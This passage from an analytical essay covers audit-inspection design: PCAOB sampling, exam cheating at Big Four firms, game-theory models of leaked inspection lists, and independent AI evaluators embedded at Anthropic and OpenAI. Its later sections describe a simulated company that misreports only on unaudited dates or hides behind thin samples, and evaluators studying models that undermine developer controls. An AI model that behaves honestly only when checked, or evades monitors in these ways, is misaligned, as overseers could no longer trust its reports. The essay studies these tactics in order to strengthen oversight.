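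In April, Logothetis called a firm's risk assessment of its clients a "roadmap" to the risky ones. Because the firm writes the assessment, it will know where inspectors who start from it are likely to look, and its reviewers can check those audits first. A firm might also be tempted to rate an awkward client as less risky to keep inspectors away. Logothetis expects inspectors to use their own expertise to challenge the ratings, which would limit both problems if they do it well.

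By June he was putting more emphasis on surprise. Firms "should not be able to anticipate where we focus our efforts", he said in *PCAOB Chairman Logothetis Delivers Remarks at USC SEC Financial Reporting Conference*. He also promised to keep a baseline of traditional file reviews and said inspectors might open more files than before.

An advantage of checking the system is that a firm can't prepare by fixing a few files if a control is supposed to operate in every audit, and repairing the control should help all the firm's clients. However, a firm can have good controls on paper and ignore them. Logothetis gives the example of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, where he says technical experts gave the partner the right accounting answer and the partner overruled them. The KPMG case is stronger evidence against his plan, because the people who organized the secret file reviews also ran the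 firm's system of quality control.

Much therefore depends on how many audits the inspectors still choose at random. In slides from the summer of 2026, PCAOB staff sketched 10 to 25 "random, traditional" reviews a year at a large firm with lower risks and 25 to 60 at one with higher risks, plus audits targeted by risk. At the lower-risk firm, inspectors could also rely partly on the firm's own testing of its controls. But the staff also asked in the slides whether selection should be mainly random, mainly risk-based or a combination, so some of the "random" reviews might not be chosen by lot. The PCAOB (2026) stressed in August that the Board had not approved any of this material.

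If a tenth of a firm's ordinary audits were deficient, 10 random picks would include none of the deficient ones about 35 percent of the time, compared with about 7 percent for 25 picks. The Big Four now get 12 random picks each, so a firm that the PCAOB considered low-risk could end up with a weaker check on its ordinary work than it has today.

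## Cheating on ethics and training exams

The PCAOB's plan to rely more on firms' quality controls will work only if they keep honest records of those controls. One such record shows which staff have passed the firm's training exams. Between 2019 and 2025, regulators penalized at least 15 firms in the Big Four networks, across ten countries, after staff cheated on such exams.

### Why firms test their staff

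In most American states, an accountant must pass an ethics exam to get a license. Keeping the license typically takes 120 hours of further training every three years. According to the SEC's 2019 order, KPMG required more than that and provided training itself through online courses, each ending in an exam. The courses counted toward keeping the license, so KPMG ran the exams and recorded the results that its auditors needed to keep practicing.

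The firm also had a reason to want everyone to pass. When PCAOB inspectors assess its quality controls, records showing that everyone passed are convenient evidence that staff are well trained.

KPMG auditors had three attempts at each exam. After a second failure, the firm told the auditor's performance manager. After a third, the auditor had to retake the course and could not do audit work until they passed. Staff also understood that failing could reduce their pay.

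### How staff cheated

Most of those who cheated shared answers. At KPMG in the United States, people who had passed an exam emailed pictures of their answers to colleagues or gave them printed copies. Staff at PwC Canada posted answers on shared servers, and those at KPMG Australia sent them by text and instant message, according to AB Magazine.

Others took the exams together. In 2018 Marc Hogeboom, a partner at KPMG's Dutch firm, asked subordinates to help him pass a test for audit supervisors, and one eventually agreed to sit with him while he took it. The PCAOB's *In the Matter of Marc Hogeboom* (2024) also describes two tests that the chairman of the firm's supervisory board took in 2021 with a staff member beside him. The chairman left one test early for a meeting, and the staff member finished it for him.

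A third group lowered the pass mark by editing the link to the exam. Until November 2015, KPMG sent each person a web link that contained the text "MasteryScore=70", and the server passed anyone who got at least 70 percent. Someone who changed the 70 to 20 before opening the link needed only 20 percent. At least 28 auditors edited the link four or more times, and at least one partner did it at least once. Some people passed with less than 25 percent of their answers correct, about what they would score by guessing on a test with four options per question.

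EY's exams had a similar weakness. From 2012 to 2015, more than 200 of its American auditors used a software flaw that could let them pass with as few as one correct answer, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Ernst & Young LLP* (2022). An internal whistleblower reported the flaw in December 2014.

The newest way to cheat is to ask an AI. In July 2025 a partner at KPMG Australia took a mandatory course on AI, for which participants had to download a reference manual. The partner uploaded the manual to an AI tool to help answer an exam question, according to Outlook Business' *KPMG Australia Partner Fined $7,000 for Using AI to Cheat in Training*. KPMG used software to detect the cheating in August (Accounting Times' *KPMG partner uses AI to cheat on AI test, faces fine* (2026)). The firm made the partner retake the test and give up more than A$10,000 of future income.

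By February 2026 KPMG Australia had found 28 cases of staff using AI in internal tests since July, involving one partner and 27 people at manager level or below. HRD's *KPMG partner fined over AI exam breach* reports that the firm introduced new monitoring tools in 2024. It plans to publish the number of AI cases separately in its annual results, according to International Accounting Bulletin. The true number is probably higher, because an auditor who uses a chatbot on a personal phone may leave no message or witness, unlike one who gets answers from a colleague.

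### KPMG and EY in the United States

KPMG's $50 million penalty in 2019 covered both exam cheating and the stolen inspection lists, but the SEC did not say how much was for each. It found that auditors at every level had shared answers. Most of the misconduct was among junior staff, and many people did it only once. But partners in charge of audits also took part, and some asked their subordinates for answers. KPMG told the SEC after its leaders learned of possible cheating. In its order, the SEC did not explain how they learned of it or how many people were involved.

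Some partners then tried to cover up the cheating. In autumn 2018, Timothy Daly asked another partner, Michael Bellach, for the answers to a required exam, and Bellach texted him pictures of them. When KPMG began to investigate and told all staff to preserve documents, both men deleted the texts, and Daly told investigators he had received no answers. A third partner, John Donovan, had traded answers with his own team and denied it. The SEC (2020) suspended all three. Daly could apply for reinstatement after three years, Bellach after two and Donovan after one.

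EY paid twice as much, which the SEC's *Ernst & Young to Pay $100 Million Penalty for Employees Cheating* (2022) calls the largest penalty the agency had ever imposed on an audit firm. From 2017 to 2021, 49 of EY's auditors sent or received answers to the ethics exams for a CPA license. Hundreds more cheated on training courses, including some on ethics.

The SEC also penalized EY for failing to disclose a tip about cheating. On June 19, 2019, two days after the KPMG order, the SEC asked EY whether it had received any complaints about cheating. The same day, an EY employee told a manager about receiving answers to an ethics exam in an email from an auditor. EY replied on June 20 and described five past matters, none of which suggested a current problem. Senior EY lawyers who had reviewed the reply knew about the new tip by June 21, but they did not correct the reply.

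By the fall, EY's own investigation had confirmed cheating in several offices, and its lawyers discussed the investigation with the firm's executive committee in October. EY decided to wait to tell the PCAOB until it knew more about the extent of the cheating and had "a credible plan" to deal with it. That took another four months. The PCAOB finally told the SEC in March 2020.

One SEC commissioner dissented, in *When Voluntary Means Mandatory and Forever* (Peirce, 2022). She called the cheating "plain misconduct" and would have supported a case about that alone. But she pointed out that the SEC's request was voluntary and gave EY one day to respond, and said she knew of no law requiring EY to update its answer. She also found the size of the penalty puzzling, since KPMG had paid half as much for cheating and altering past audit work.

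Peirce is right that leaving out a tip from the previous day proves little. EY's silence over the following nine months is harder to excuse, because EY knew what the SEC was looking for and had found it. EY may have had no legal duty to speak, but it left the SEC with a false picture of the firm.

### The Dutch firms

KPMG Netherlands had several chances to discover cheating among its staff. In June 2020 it learned that hundreds of staff at a KPMG service center in India, which supported its audits, had shared answers, some of them with KPMG's British firm. It did not check whether its own staff had done the same. It told the PCAOB about the Indian center in October 2021, and only because inspectors asked directly.

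The PCAOB and the Dutch financial markets regulator, the AFM, were investigating by February 2022. In March, KPMG Netherlands told them it had not investigated because it had no indications of cheating. The firm had sent the reply to its management board and supervisory board for approval. Hogeboom, by then head of the audit practice, sat on the management board, and the chairman who had left his test early sat on the supervisory board, so at least two of the people reviewing the statement had reason to know it was false.

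A whistleblower reported cheating inside the firm that July. The firm started a limited investigation and told the PCAOB three more times that it had seen no earlier signs. In November, Hogeboom and the chief executive asked the regulators for a video meeting to convey how seriously the firm was taking the matter. The next month, Hogeboom told the chief executive that a subordinate had once sent him answers, but he gave the wrong dates. She told nobody for about six months. The truth came out in June 2023, when a second whistleblower reported Hogeboom.

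The cheating lasted from 2017 to 2022 and involved more than 500 people, according to Ho's *US Regulator Fines Dutch Affiliates of Deloitte, EY, PwC $8.5M*. The PCAOB (2024) fined the firm $25 million, its largest fine at the time. It also fined Hogeboom $150,000 and permanently barred him from working for a registered firm. Neither the firm nor Hogeboom admitted or denied the findings.

The scandal led the AFM to order the other big Dutch firms to investigate themselves (SaharaReporters, 2024). All three of KPMG's main rivals had the same problem, and in June 2025 the PCAOB (2025) fined Deloitte and PwC $3 million each and EY $2.5 million. Hundreds of people at each firm had cheated between 2018 and 2022, including partners at all three and senior leaders at Deloitte and PwC.

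Together the three firms were fined about a third as much as KPMG Netherlands, though their cheating seems to have been on a similar scale. The PCAOB said their fines would have been significantly larger without their "extraordinary cooperation". So KPMG Netherlands' false statements probably added more to its fine than the cheating did.

### Smaller cases

The table covers nine other firms. Its figures come from Compliance Week's *Audit exam cheating findings spark concern of endemic trend*, Murphy (2024), The Accountant, King & Spalding's *PCAOB Sanctions Israeli Audit Firm for Quality Control Violations* (2025) and Guo's study *Audit quality following regulatory enforcement against audit firms' exam cheating scandals*.

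| Firm | Date of penalty | People involved | Fine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KPMG Australia | September 2021 | About 1,100 | $450,000 |
| PwC Canada | February 2022 | More than 1,100 | $950,000 (from two regulators) |
| KPMG UK | December 2022 | Hundreds | $2 million |
| KPMG Colombia | December 2022 | Number not given | $4 million |
| PwC Hong Kong | November 2023 | Over 1,000, together with PwC China | $4 million |
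| PwC China | November 2023 | See PwC Hong Kong | $3 million |
| Deloitte Philippines | April 2024 | Audit partners and other staff | $1 million |
| Deloitte Indonesia | April 2024 | More than 200 | $1 million |
| PwC Israel | February 2025 | Hundreds | $2.75 million |

The two Deloitte firms reported themselves to the PCAOB, a Deloitte spokesperson told CFO Dive.

The fines bear little relation to the number of people who cheated. KPMG Australia paid about $400 per person, while KPMG Netherlands paid nearly $50,000. Lying to investigators explains part of the gap. The PCAOB also became harsher between the two fines. According to *Chair Williams Press Conference Remarks*, its total penalties set a record in 2022 and again in 2023.

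It is hard to tell whether the cheating has since declined. The PCAOB posted no enforcement orders on its website between January 13 and July 21, 2026, according to Thomson Reuters, so the lack of new exam cases in those months is very weak evidence of a decline.

### Why it spread

Old answers are useful only if the next person gets the same questions, so the firms must have reused many questions. Staff took the tests online, and the firms did little to monitor them. KPMG Netherlands' software recorded when each person opened and finished a test, but the firm used these records only to check that people had completed their courses. An auditor who passed an hour-long test in three minutes would not have stood out.

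EY relied on warnings. It added prominent ones to its training exams after the software flaw came to light, and the managing partner in Denver warned staff there when some shared answers in 2016. After two employees cheated on an ethics exam in 2017, the firm told its American staff that sharing answers "is CHEATING" and to "Take it seriously!" But it introduced no new controls to detect cheating. On June 19, 2019, EY's US chair wrote to everyone about the KPMG penalty and the importance of integrity. After that message, 91 auditors asked for, used or shared answers.

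The KPMG penalty of June 2019 did not stop cheating in the Netherlands either. The overwhelming majority of the hundreds who cheated at KPMG Netherlands did so at least once after that date. All four Dutch firms were slow to warn their staff. Deloitte began adding warnings to some tests in November 2019 but did not cover all its mandatory audit and compliance courses until 2022, and PwC still had not done so at the end of that year. EY's experience in the United States suggests that faster warnings would have helped only modestly.

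Many of those who cheated at EY said they had been too busy with work or had failed the exam several times. The AFM's *Deloitte, PwC and EY fined for exam fraud, now under intensive supervision* (2025) also mentions time pressure, along with commercial interests, a lack of direction and bad examples. These explanations are related, because training takes time away from client work, and a partner who is short of time can ask a junior for the answers.

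Partners' involvement probably did harm out of proportion to their number. In 2019 Hogeboom received test answers from a subordinate and told him it was wrong, but did not report it to the compliance department. The next year, as head of the audit practice, he got several subordinates to help him with tests. Any of them would have found it awkward to refuse, and more awkward to report him.

Few people reported the cheating. Nobody used KPMG's ethics hotline to report answer sharing in the United States before the firm began its investigation. At EY, many of those who knew about the cheating and kept quiet said they had wanted to protect colleagues, or had not realized that sharing answers was cheating. The second excuse is hard to believe, because EY had told staff in capital letters that it was. It is more plausible at KPMG Netherlands, where the rules required staff to act with integrity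 but did not specifically mention sharing test answers until early 2021.

Fines may be too small to change this. In Law360's *After EY Cheating Scandal, Will The 'Big Four' Finally Get It?*, law professor John Coffee said that a firm caught again should lose the right to represent American clients for a year. He also pointed out that the largest companies have few other auditors to choose from, which lets the Big Four survive some damage to their reputations. That lack of choice would also make a suspension hard on their clients.

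### Were the exams only a formality?

An auditor might say that the tests were box-ticking exercises, and that copying the answers did no harm if a busy professional already knew the material. This was presumably true of some courses and some people. The firms also seem to have treated the tests as a formality, since they checked that staff had passed but hardly ever asked how.

KPMG staff also cheated on exams for training that the SEC had ordered after a failed audit. In August 2017 the SEC settled a case over KPMG's audit of an oil and gas company and required the firm's auditors to take at least 12 hours of training in the areas where the audit had gone wrong. The training was meant to keep the firm from repeating its mistakes, and the record of compliance was false for anyone who copied the answers. KPMG later made everyone covered by the order retake the tests.

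Other courses dealt with ordinary audit work. Daly's exam covered lease accounting. EY's auditors cheated on a course called Summary of Audit Differences, which is meant to ensure they can judge whether a client's accounts are fairly presented. At the Dutch firms, staff shared answers on PCAOB audit requirements and on auditors' independence from their clients.

The EY staff who cheated because they kept failing are the best evidence against the argument that the exams were box-ticking. The questions may have been badly written, but the exams were evidently not a formality for these staff. At KPMG, a third failure kept an auditor off audits until they passed. An auditor who copied the answers on the third attempt went straight back to work, and neither the firm nor its inspectors could know that the auditor had not learned the material.

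### What the cheating means for audit quality

The SEC and PCAOB orders against KPMG, EY and Hogeboom do not link the exam cheating to any particular faulty audit. Someone who copied answers about lease accounting may have known the rules well, or may never have audited a company with important leases. The orders show that the firms could not rely on their own training records, and that hundreds of auditors were willing to put their names to a false record. It is reasonable to worry that some of them would also sign off an audit step they had not performed, but the orders contain no evidence that they did.

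Guo's study comes closest to testing the link. It covers American listed companies from 2004 to 2023 and eight penalties for exam cheating. Guo tested whether the penalized firms changed how they audited, compared with firms that had not been penalized. The measure was how often auditors issued an "adverse" opinion, which reports a serious weakness in a client's internal controls. Clients dislike these opinions and may leave an auditor who issues one.

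The penalized firms issued more adverse opinions afterwards. The extra ones went to clients that later had to correct their accounts, so the auditors were probably finding real weaknesses rather than just becoming more cautious. The firms' fees also rose, which Guo attributes to extra work, and clients became more likely to leave. Other audit firms in the same country also improved, but other firms in the same network did not.

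This suggests that penalties for exam cheating make firms audit better. It does not show that the cheating had made their audits worse, since a firm might become more careful after any large public penalty. KPMG's case is especially hard to interpret because the same order also punished it for stealing inspection lists and rewriting files, which gave it much stronger reasons to change its audits. Six of the eight penalties appear to have been against firms outside the United States, so the American firms of KPMG and EY probably account for most of the affected clients in Guo's data.

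Some evidence suggests that training matters. Blann, Kleppe and Moon (2023) found in *Do Accounting Firms Benefit from Human Capital Investments?* that audit quality improved for Deloitte's clients, relative to other companies, after the firm opened a central training facility, Deloitte University. If good training improves audits, skipping it could do harm. But the study was not about cheating, and a purpose-built training center is very different from an online course with a short test.

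A better test would check whether audits run by people who cheated differ from other audits at the same firm. Guo could not do this because regulators generally do not publish the names or offices of those involved. The firms know many of the names from their own investigations, and the PCAOB has its inspection results, so together they could make the comparison.

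## What a leaked or predictable sample does to deterrence

Inspections are supposed to make careless auditing more expensive than careful auditing. A leaked or predictable selection list changes how the two compare, and a small model shows by how much. The model treats the firm as a single decision-maker that cares only about cost. This assumption is unfair to many auditors, but partners do face pressure to keep costs down.

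Suppose a careful audit costs the firm c more per file than a poor one. Inspectors open a randomly chosen share q of the files and always recognize poor work. Each poor file they open costs the firm F in fines, lost clients and damaged reputation. A poor file therefore costs the firm qF on average in these losses, so careful work pays if qF is greater than c.

If an inspector checks 5 percent of files (q = 0.05) and the penalty for each skimped file it finds is 100 (F = 100), skimping costs the firm an average of 5 per file. Careful work costs 2 per file (c = 2), so the firm works carefully. Any inspection rate above 2 percent would be enough to deter skimping. F and c are in arbitrary units, and nobody has published real values for them, so these numbers are only illustrative.

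Anything that lowers F weakens deterrence. A law firm wrote in July 2026 that there had never been a better time to challenge PCAOB inspection findings, according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog. If firms could get 60 percent of findings removed, the average loss from a poor file that inspectors opened would fall from 100 to 40, and careful work would only break even.

### A list that arrives after the work is done

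Now suppose the firm always learns which files the inspectors will open, after it has finished the audits but while it can still rewrite the files. Rewriting a file costs r = 3, compared with 2 for doing the work carefully in the first place. The firm can skimp on every audit and rewrite only the 5 percent of files that inspectors will read, which costs an average of qr = 0.05 × 3 = 0.15 per file. For a firm with 1,000 audits, the total cost falls from 2,000 to 150.

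Raising F no longer helps, because the inspectors never see a poor file. To deter skimping, the regulator has to penalize rewriting itself. If it catches a rewritten file with probability d and the firm then loses G, the firm does better by working carefully when q(r + dG) exceeds c. With these numbers, dG must exceed 37.

| Chance of catching a rewritten file | Penalty needed | Compared with F |
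| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | Over 74 | 0.74 times |
| 10% | Over 370 | 3.7 times |
| 1% | Over 3,700 | 37 times |

The PCAOB noticed nothing at KPMG for 21 months, so its own chance of catching the rewriting was probably low. The firm also had to worry about its own staff, and one of them did expose the scheme. (If dG rises above 97, the firm would rather accept a deficiency than rewrite the file, so F matters again.)

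A leak weakens audits only if the auditors expect it. KPMG's teams had already signed their opinions when Wada read out the 13 names in March 2016, and most of them never learned of the leak. It therefore probably damaged the inspection results more than the audits. A firm whose partners knew it got the list every year would be closer to the model.

### A list with some of the names missing

If the firm will learn only a share s of the sample, skimping costs it q(sr + (1 − s)F) on average. Careful work is still cheaper than skimping as long as s is below about 0.62. Deterrence can therefore survive a fairly large leak, because the firm has to decide whether to skimp before it knows which names will be missing from the leaked list.

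The 13 names leaked to KPMG in 2016 were about a quarter of its inspections in a normal year. If a quarter of inspections leaked, skimping would still cost about 3.8 per file, well above 2. But 11 of the 13 were banks or other financial companies. If bank audit teams could count on a warning, the full-leak case would apply to them, even if teams auditing retailers or manufacturers got no warning.

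The calculation also assumes that the leaked names reveal nothing about the others. *Security Games with Information Leakage* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2015) gives an example of how much a defender can lose when that assumption is wrong. The defender has two guards for four targets. If the attacker strikes target 1 or 2, the defender gains 1 when that target is guarded and loses 2 when it is not. For targets 3 and 4, the defender gains 2 when the target is guarded and loses 1 when it is not. The table shows the defender's average result when the attacker chooses the best target, first without a leak and then after learning whether target 1 has a guard.

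| How the defender places the guards | No leak | Target 1's status leaks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Together, at 1 and 2 two-thirds of the time and otherwise at 3 and 4 | 0 | −1.33 |
| In any of the six possible pairs, with the same chance of a guard at each target | 0 | −0.89 |
| One always at target 1, the other varying | −0.33 | −0.33 |

In the first row, an attacker who learns one leaked fact can work out the whole plan. The last row is the best the defender can do if the leak is certain. Target 1 always has a guard, so the attacker learns nothing new from the leak, but the defender accepts a worse result even in years without one.

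Audit inspectors have the first problem whenever their choices fall into recognizable groups. On Sweet's first day at KPMG, Middendorf already knew that the PCAOB had reserved time in San Francisco, and he guessed from this that it would inspect the Wells Fargo audit.

### A list that arrives before the work is done

If the firm knows the sample before it does the audits, it doesn't need to rewrite anything. It can audit the listed 5 percent carefully and skimp on the rest, at an average cost of 0.1 per file. Neither penalty in the model applies, because every file inspectors open is good and none is false. The regulator can still punish the firm for stealing the list, as it could have punished KPMG over the 2017 lists, but it cannot punish a firm for guessing the sample correctly.

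This is better for the clients on the list, who get a proper audit instead of a repaired file, but the other clients are no better off. If the firm knows only part of the list in advance, it still gains from auditing the remaining files carefully until it knows about 61 percent of the list, almost the same limit as before.

Sometimes an inspector should announce the sample anyway. Suppose F is only 30. With a secret 5 percent sample, the expected penalty for skimping is 1.5 per file, less than the gain of 2, so the firm skimps everywhere. If the inspector announces which files it will open, the firm will at least do those properly, since skimping on one would certainly bring the penalty of 30. Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, made this argument about school exams, comparing them to policing speeding. A few hidden police cars may slow nobody down, but a few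 visible ones slow traffic where they are parked. Lazear concluded that schools should announce exactly what a test will cover when students find learning difficult.

The argument applies to an inspector with few staff and weak penalties, provided it cares mainly about the files it announces. It applies less well to the PCAOB, because audit committees use its inspection results to judge a firm's other audits.

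### Inspection games

Mathematicians call problems of this kind inspection games. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, in *Inspection games*, trace the field to research on arms control in the 1960s and describe later uses in auditing and environmental surveillance. The basic difficulty is that the inspected party can adapt to any fixed plan, for example by saving its violations for March if the inspector never comes then.

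In a classic version by Melvin Dresher, the inspector has fewer visits than there are periods to watch, and the other side can count the visits. Suppose there are two periods, one visit and one intended violation, and the violator loses 1 if caught and gains 1 if not. If the inspector announces the date, the violator uses the other period and gains 1. Formulas for a more general game in *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) imply that the inspector should visit in the first period with probability one-third and otherwise wait for the second, which reduces the violator's expected gain to one-third.

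The inspector tends to wait because the violator can do anything once the visit is over. Aobdia found a similar effect in real audits, where quality fell in the year after an audit passed inspection, partly because another inspection of the same client had become less likely.

An inspector can make the odds of inspection public. In the ordinary inspection game, both sides choose at random, so some violations still happen. Michael Maschler showed in the 1960s that an inspector does better if it can commit to a random schedule. The other side then acts legally for as long as any inspections remain, as von Stengel explains. The PCAOB can partly commit in this way because the law requires it to inspect the largest firms every year, whether or not it expects to find anything. It could tell every firm that each audit has at least a 3 percent chance of inspection. This would not weaken deterrence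 as long as nobody learned which audits had been drawn.

### Choosing by risk or by lot

In 2025 the PCAOB chose 48 of KPMG's audits by risk and 12 at random. In the model, the random picks deter firms from skimping on audits that look safe.

Suppose a firm has 1,000 audits, 100 of which look risky, and an inspector can open 50 files. Skimping on an audit saves the firm 2 units but brings a penalty of 100 if the inspector opens that file. If the inspector takes all 50 files from the risky group, the firm can safely skimp on the other 900. If the inspector draws 10 of the 50 at random from those 900, each has a 1.1 percent chance of inspection, so the expected penalty for skimping is 1.1, still less than the saving. The inspector must draw 19 to raise the expected penalty above 2. That leaves 31 for the risky audits, where the expected penalty is 31 per file, far more than deterrence requires.

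So deterrence alone would favor many more random picks than most inspectors make. But inspectors also want to find bad audits and get them corrected, which is the argument for choosing by risk. Across the Big Four from 2023 to 2025, inspectors found deficiencies in 20 percent of the audits they chose by risk and about 10 percent of the others. If they chose ten audits at random instead of by risk, they would therefore find roughly one fewer deficient audit. Missing a deficient audit may also matter more at a risky company, because its accounts are more likely to contain an error.

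Random selection can also cost more to run. The EPA published its air-monitoring calendar partly because a technician has to collect the filter from each intermittent monitor, and a regular schedule makes those visits cheaper. Zou had found cleaner air on monitored days, and the EPA's Office of Inspector General later looked for the same pattern site by site. Its *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) reports that 151 of 423 sites on an intermittent schedule (36 percent) had significantly worse air on average when the monitor was off, compared with 22 of 609 sites (4 percent) meant to run every day.

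That comparison exaggerates the difference, because daily monitors are rarely off, which leaves the statistical test few off-days to compare. The direction of the gaps is more convincing. Among the intermittent sites with a significant difference, 151 had dirtier air when the monitor was off and only 17 when it was on. The daily sites split almost evenly, 22 to 24.

The watchdog did not find malicious behavior at any site, and it did not exclude wildfires and similar events, which might have distorted the results. The EPA office responsible said its own analyses did not support the findings, but it did not share those analyses. The office nevertheless stopped publishing the calendar in December 2024. If the gap at intermittent sites shrinks from 2025 onwards, that would be good evidence that the calendar caused the gap.

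Keeping the sampling schedule secret does not help if the polluter can see the monitor's readings. According to a news report that EPA OIG cites, a Texas company allegedly used readings from a state monitor, which it received every five minutes, to adjust its emissions so that the monitor would detect less.

### What 12 clean audits can prove

Inspectors can also use random picks to estimate how good a firm's ordinary audits are. None of KPMG's 12 random picks in 2025 was deficient, but this is weaker evidence of quality than it seems.

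If a share p of a firm's audits is deficient, the chance that 12 random picks are all clean is (1 − p)^12. That chance is about 5 percent when p is 22 percent, so at the usual 95 percent confidence level, 12 clean picks are consistent with a true deficiency rate of up to about 22 percent. That is higher than the 17 percent that inspectors found among the audits they chose by risk. If 17 percent of KPMG's ordinary audits had also been deficient, 12 random picks would all have been clean about one time in nine.

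To show that the rate is below 5 percent, inspectors would need 59 clean random picks in a row. At 12 a year, that would take almost five years at KPMG, by which time the early results would be weak evidence about its current audits. Combining firms helps somewhat. The PCAOB made 48 random picks at the Big Four in 2025 and found at most one deficient, which puts the upper limit on the group's rate at about 10 percent. But an audit committee wants to know about its own auditor, and the combined figure could be low even if one of the four firms were weak.

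These limits cover only the deficiencies that inspectors would have reported. The calculation also assumes that the firm did not know in advance which files inspectors would select. A firm that had the list could produce 12 clean files whatever its true deficiency rate.

### A simulated company that is honest only when audited

Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, simulated what happens when a company can see the audit dates. The setting is based on European rules for AI systems and large online platforms. A company reports one figure, between 0 and 1, every six months for six years. An auditor, in the inspector's role, checks four of the 12 reports. A dishonest company adds 0.05 to the true figure, and the auditor flags a report if the gap is too large to be sampling error. For a figure near 0.5 based on 1,000 cases,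 the threshold is 0.031.

They ran each combination 30 times.

| What the company does | Runs in which the auditor caught it | Average wait |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sees the audit dates and misreports only on other dates | None | – |
| Cannot see the dates and always misreports | All | 1.3 rounds |
| Cannot see the dates, guesses four of them and is honest on those | All | 2.1 rounds |

The data are synthetic, and much of the result follows from the set-up. Audits cannot catch a company that is honest on every audited date, and a company that guesses the dates escapes completely only if it picks the right four out of 12, one of 495 possible combinations. The first two rows differ in the company's behavior as well as in secrecy. When the dates were public and a company misreported all the time anyway, the auditor caught it just as quickly, so hiding the dates works by preventing the company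 from being honest only on the audited dates.

Hiding the audit dates also reduced misreporting. The company that had to guess the dates reported honestly on some that nobody audited, and by Burnat and Davidson's measure it misreported about a third less on unaudited dates than the company that knew the schedule.

They also tested an auditor who starts with two audits and checks every later report if a suspicious gap turns up. This worked fairly well against a company that always misreported, halving the misreporting that escaped audit. It did nothing against a company that knew the first two dates, because the auditor never saw a gap that would trigger more checks.

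The company in the simulation gains nothing by misreporting and loses nothing when caught, so the results cannot show whether a real company would misreport. The simulated auditor also knows the true figure exactly, which an inspector reading files never does.

### Hiding behind thin evidence

A company can also escape detection on the dates when the auditor does check, by basing its report on fewer cases. If it uses 100 cases instead of 1,000, the auditor has to allow for more sampling error, so the gap that triggers a flag rises from 0.031 to 0.098. An exaggeration of 0.05 is then too small to stand out from sampling error. None of the three fixed schedules in the simulation caught a company that did this, and auditing every report would not have caught it either. Drawing the audit dates in secret doesn't help, because the company doesn't need to know them.

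Burnat and Davidson's remedy is a minimum sample size. If the minimum is 500 cases, the auditor flags the company's undersized report at the first audit. If the company then reports on 500, the margin for error shrinks to 0.044 and the auditor can detect the exaggeration. But the auditor would also flag honest companies that have only 300 cases to report. Burnat and Davidson chose the sample sizes and the amount of exaggeration to make the trick work, so their simulation doesn't show how common it is.

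Audit inspections already have something like this floor, since a thin file counts against the firm. This is one reason auditors who had skimped added papers to their files before inspections.

The air-monitoring rules are looser. A state or local agency generally has to report only 75 percent of its scheduled samples, and it can give maintenance as the reason for a missing one. EPA OIG points out that an agency could schedule maintenance for days when it expects dirty air, though it found no case of this. In a preliminary 2022 analysis, EPA staff found that 79 of 1,343 fine-particle monitoring sites were missing a larger share of their data on high-pollution days than on other days. With so many sites, a few dozen could show this pattern by chance.

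## Where the same gaming can arise in AI evaluation

AI evaluators increasingly resemble audit firms in that they work from confidential evidence and publish conclusions that outsiders cannot check. Nobody yet inspects them the way the PCAOB inspects audit firms. In autumn 2026, the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Three American states also passed laws on AI auditing that year.

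### Who evaluates the developers, and on what terms

METR, a nonprofit that tests the most capable AI models, has the closest access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Under the terms in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and details of how it builds its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

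METR had weaker rights in an earlier review. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have blocked the review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

Redactions mattered much more in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for them, so readers have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust. METR listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also said Anthropic could redact any non-public information, which sounds broader than the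 narrow categories Anthropic had announced three weeks earlier, though the assessment may have had its own terms.

On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table draws on that announcement, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), a newsletter post that quotes the terms at length.

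| Evaluator at OpenAI | Work | Limits on what it can publish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Six people for four months, studying whether models try to undermine their developers' controls | OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavorable |
| METR | Looks for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest training run of one type, and sets its own priorities within it | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay |
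| Transluce | Six weeks from early December, reviewing OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception | Redactions, and nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | Studies the internal workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, but will publish some findings |

These terms fall short of the employee-like access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) calls the pilot much more restrictive, and Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the Transluce staff who take part and decides whether to grant their requests for more access. Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It will also give a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board its complete findings,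 including anything OpenAI redacts from the public version.

Apollo cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, a rule that an auditor would find strange. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. The rule may prevent mistakes based on offhand remarks, but it also gives OpenAI some control over its employees' testimony.

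Of the four, Goodfire is the least like an independent evaluator. Mowshowitz thinks its work looks a lot like contracting for OpenAI, which reportedly considered buying the company for more than $5 billion.

Governments also test models, but developers can refuse. Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the UK AI Security Institute in September 2026, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*.

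### What the law requires of evaluators

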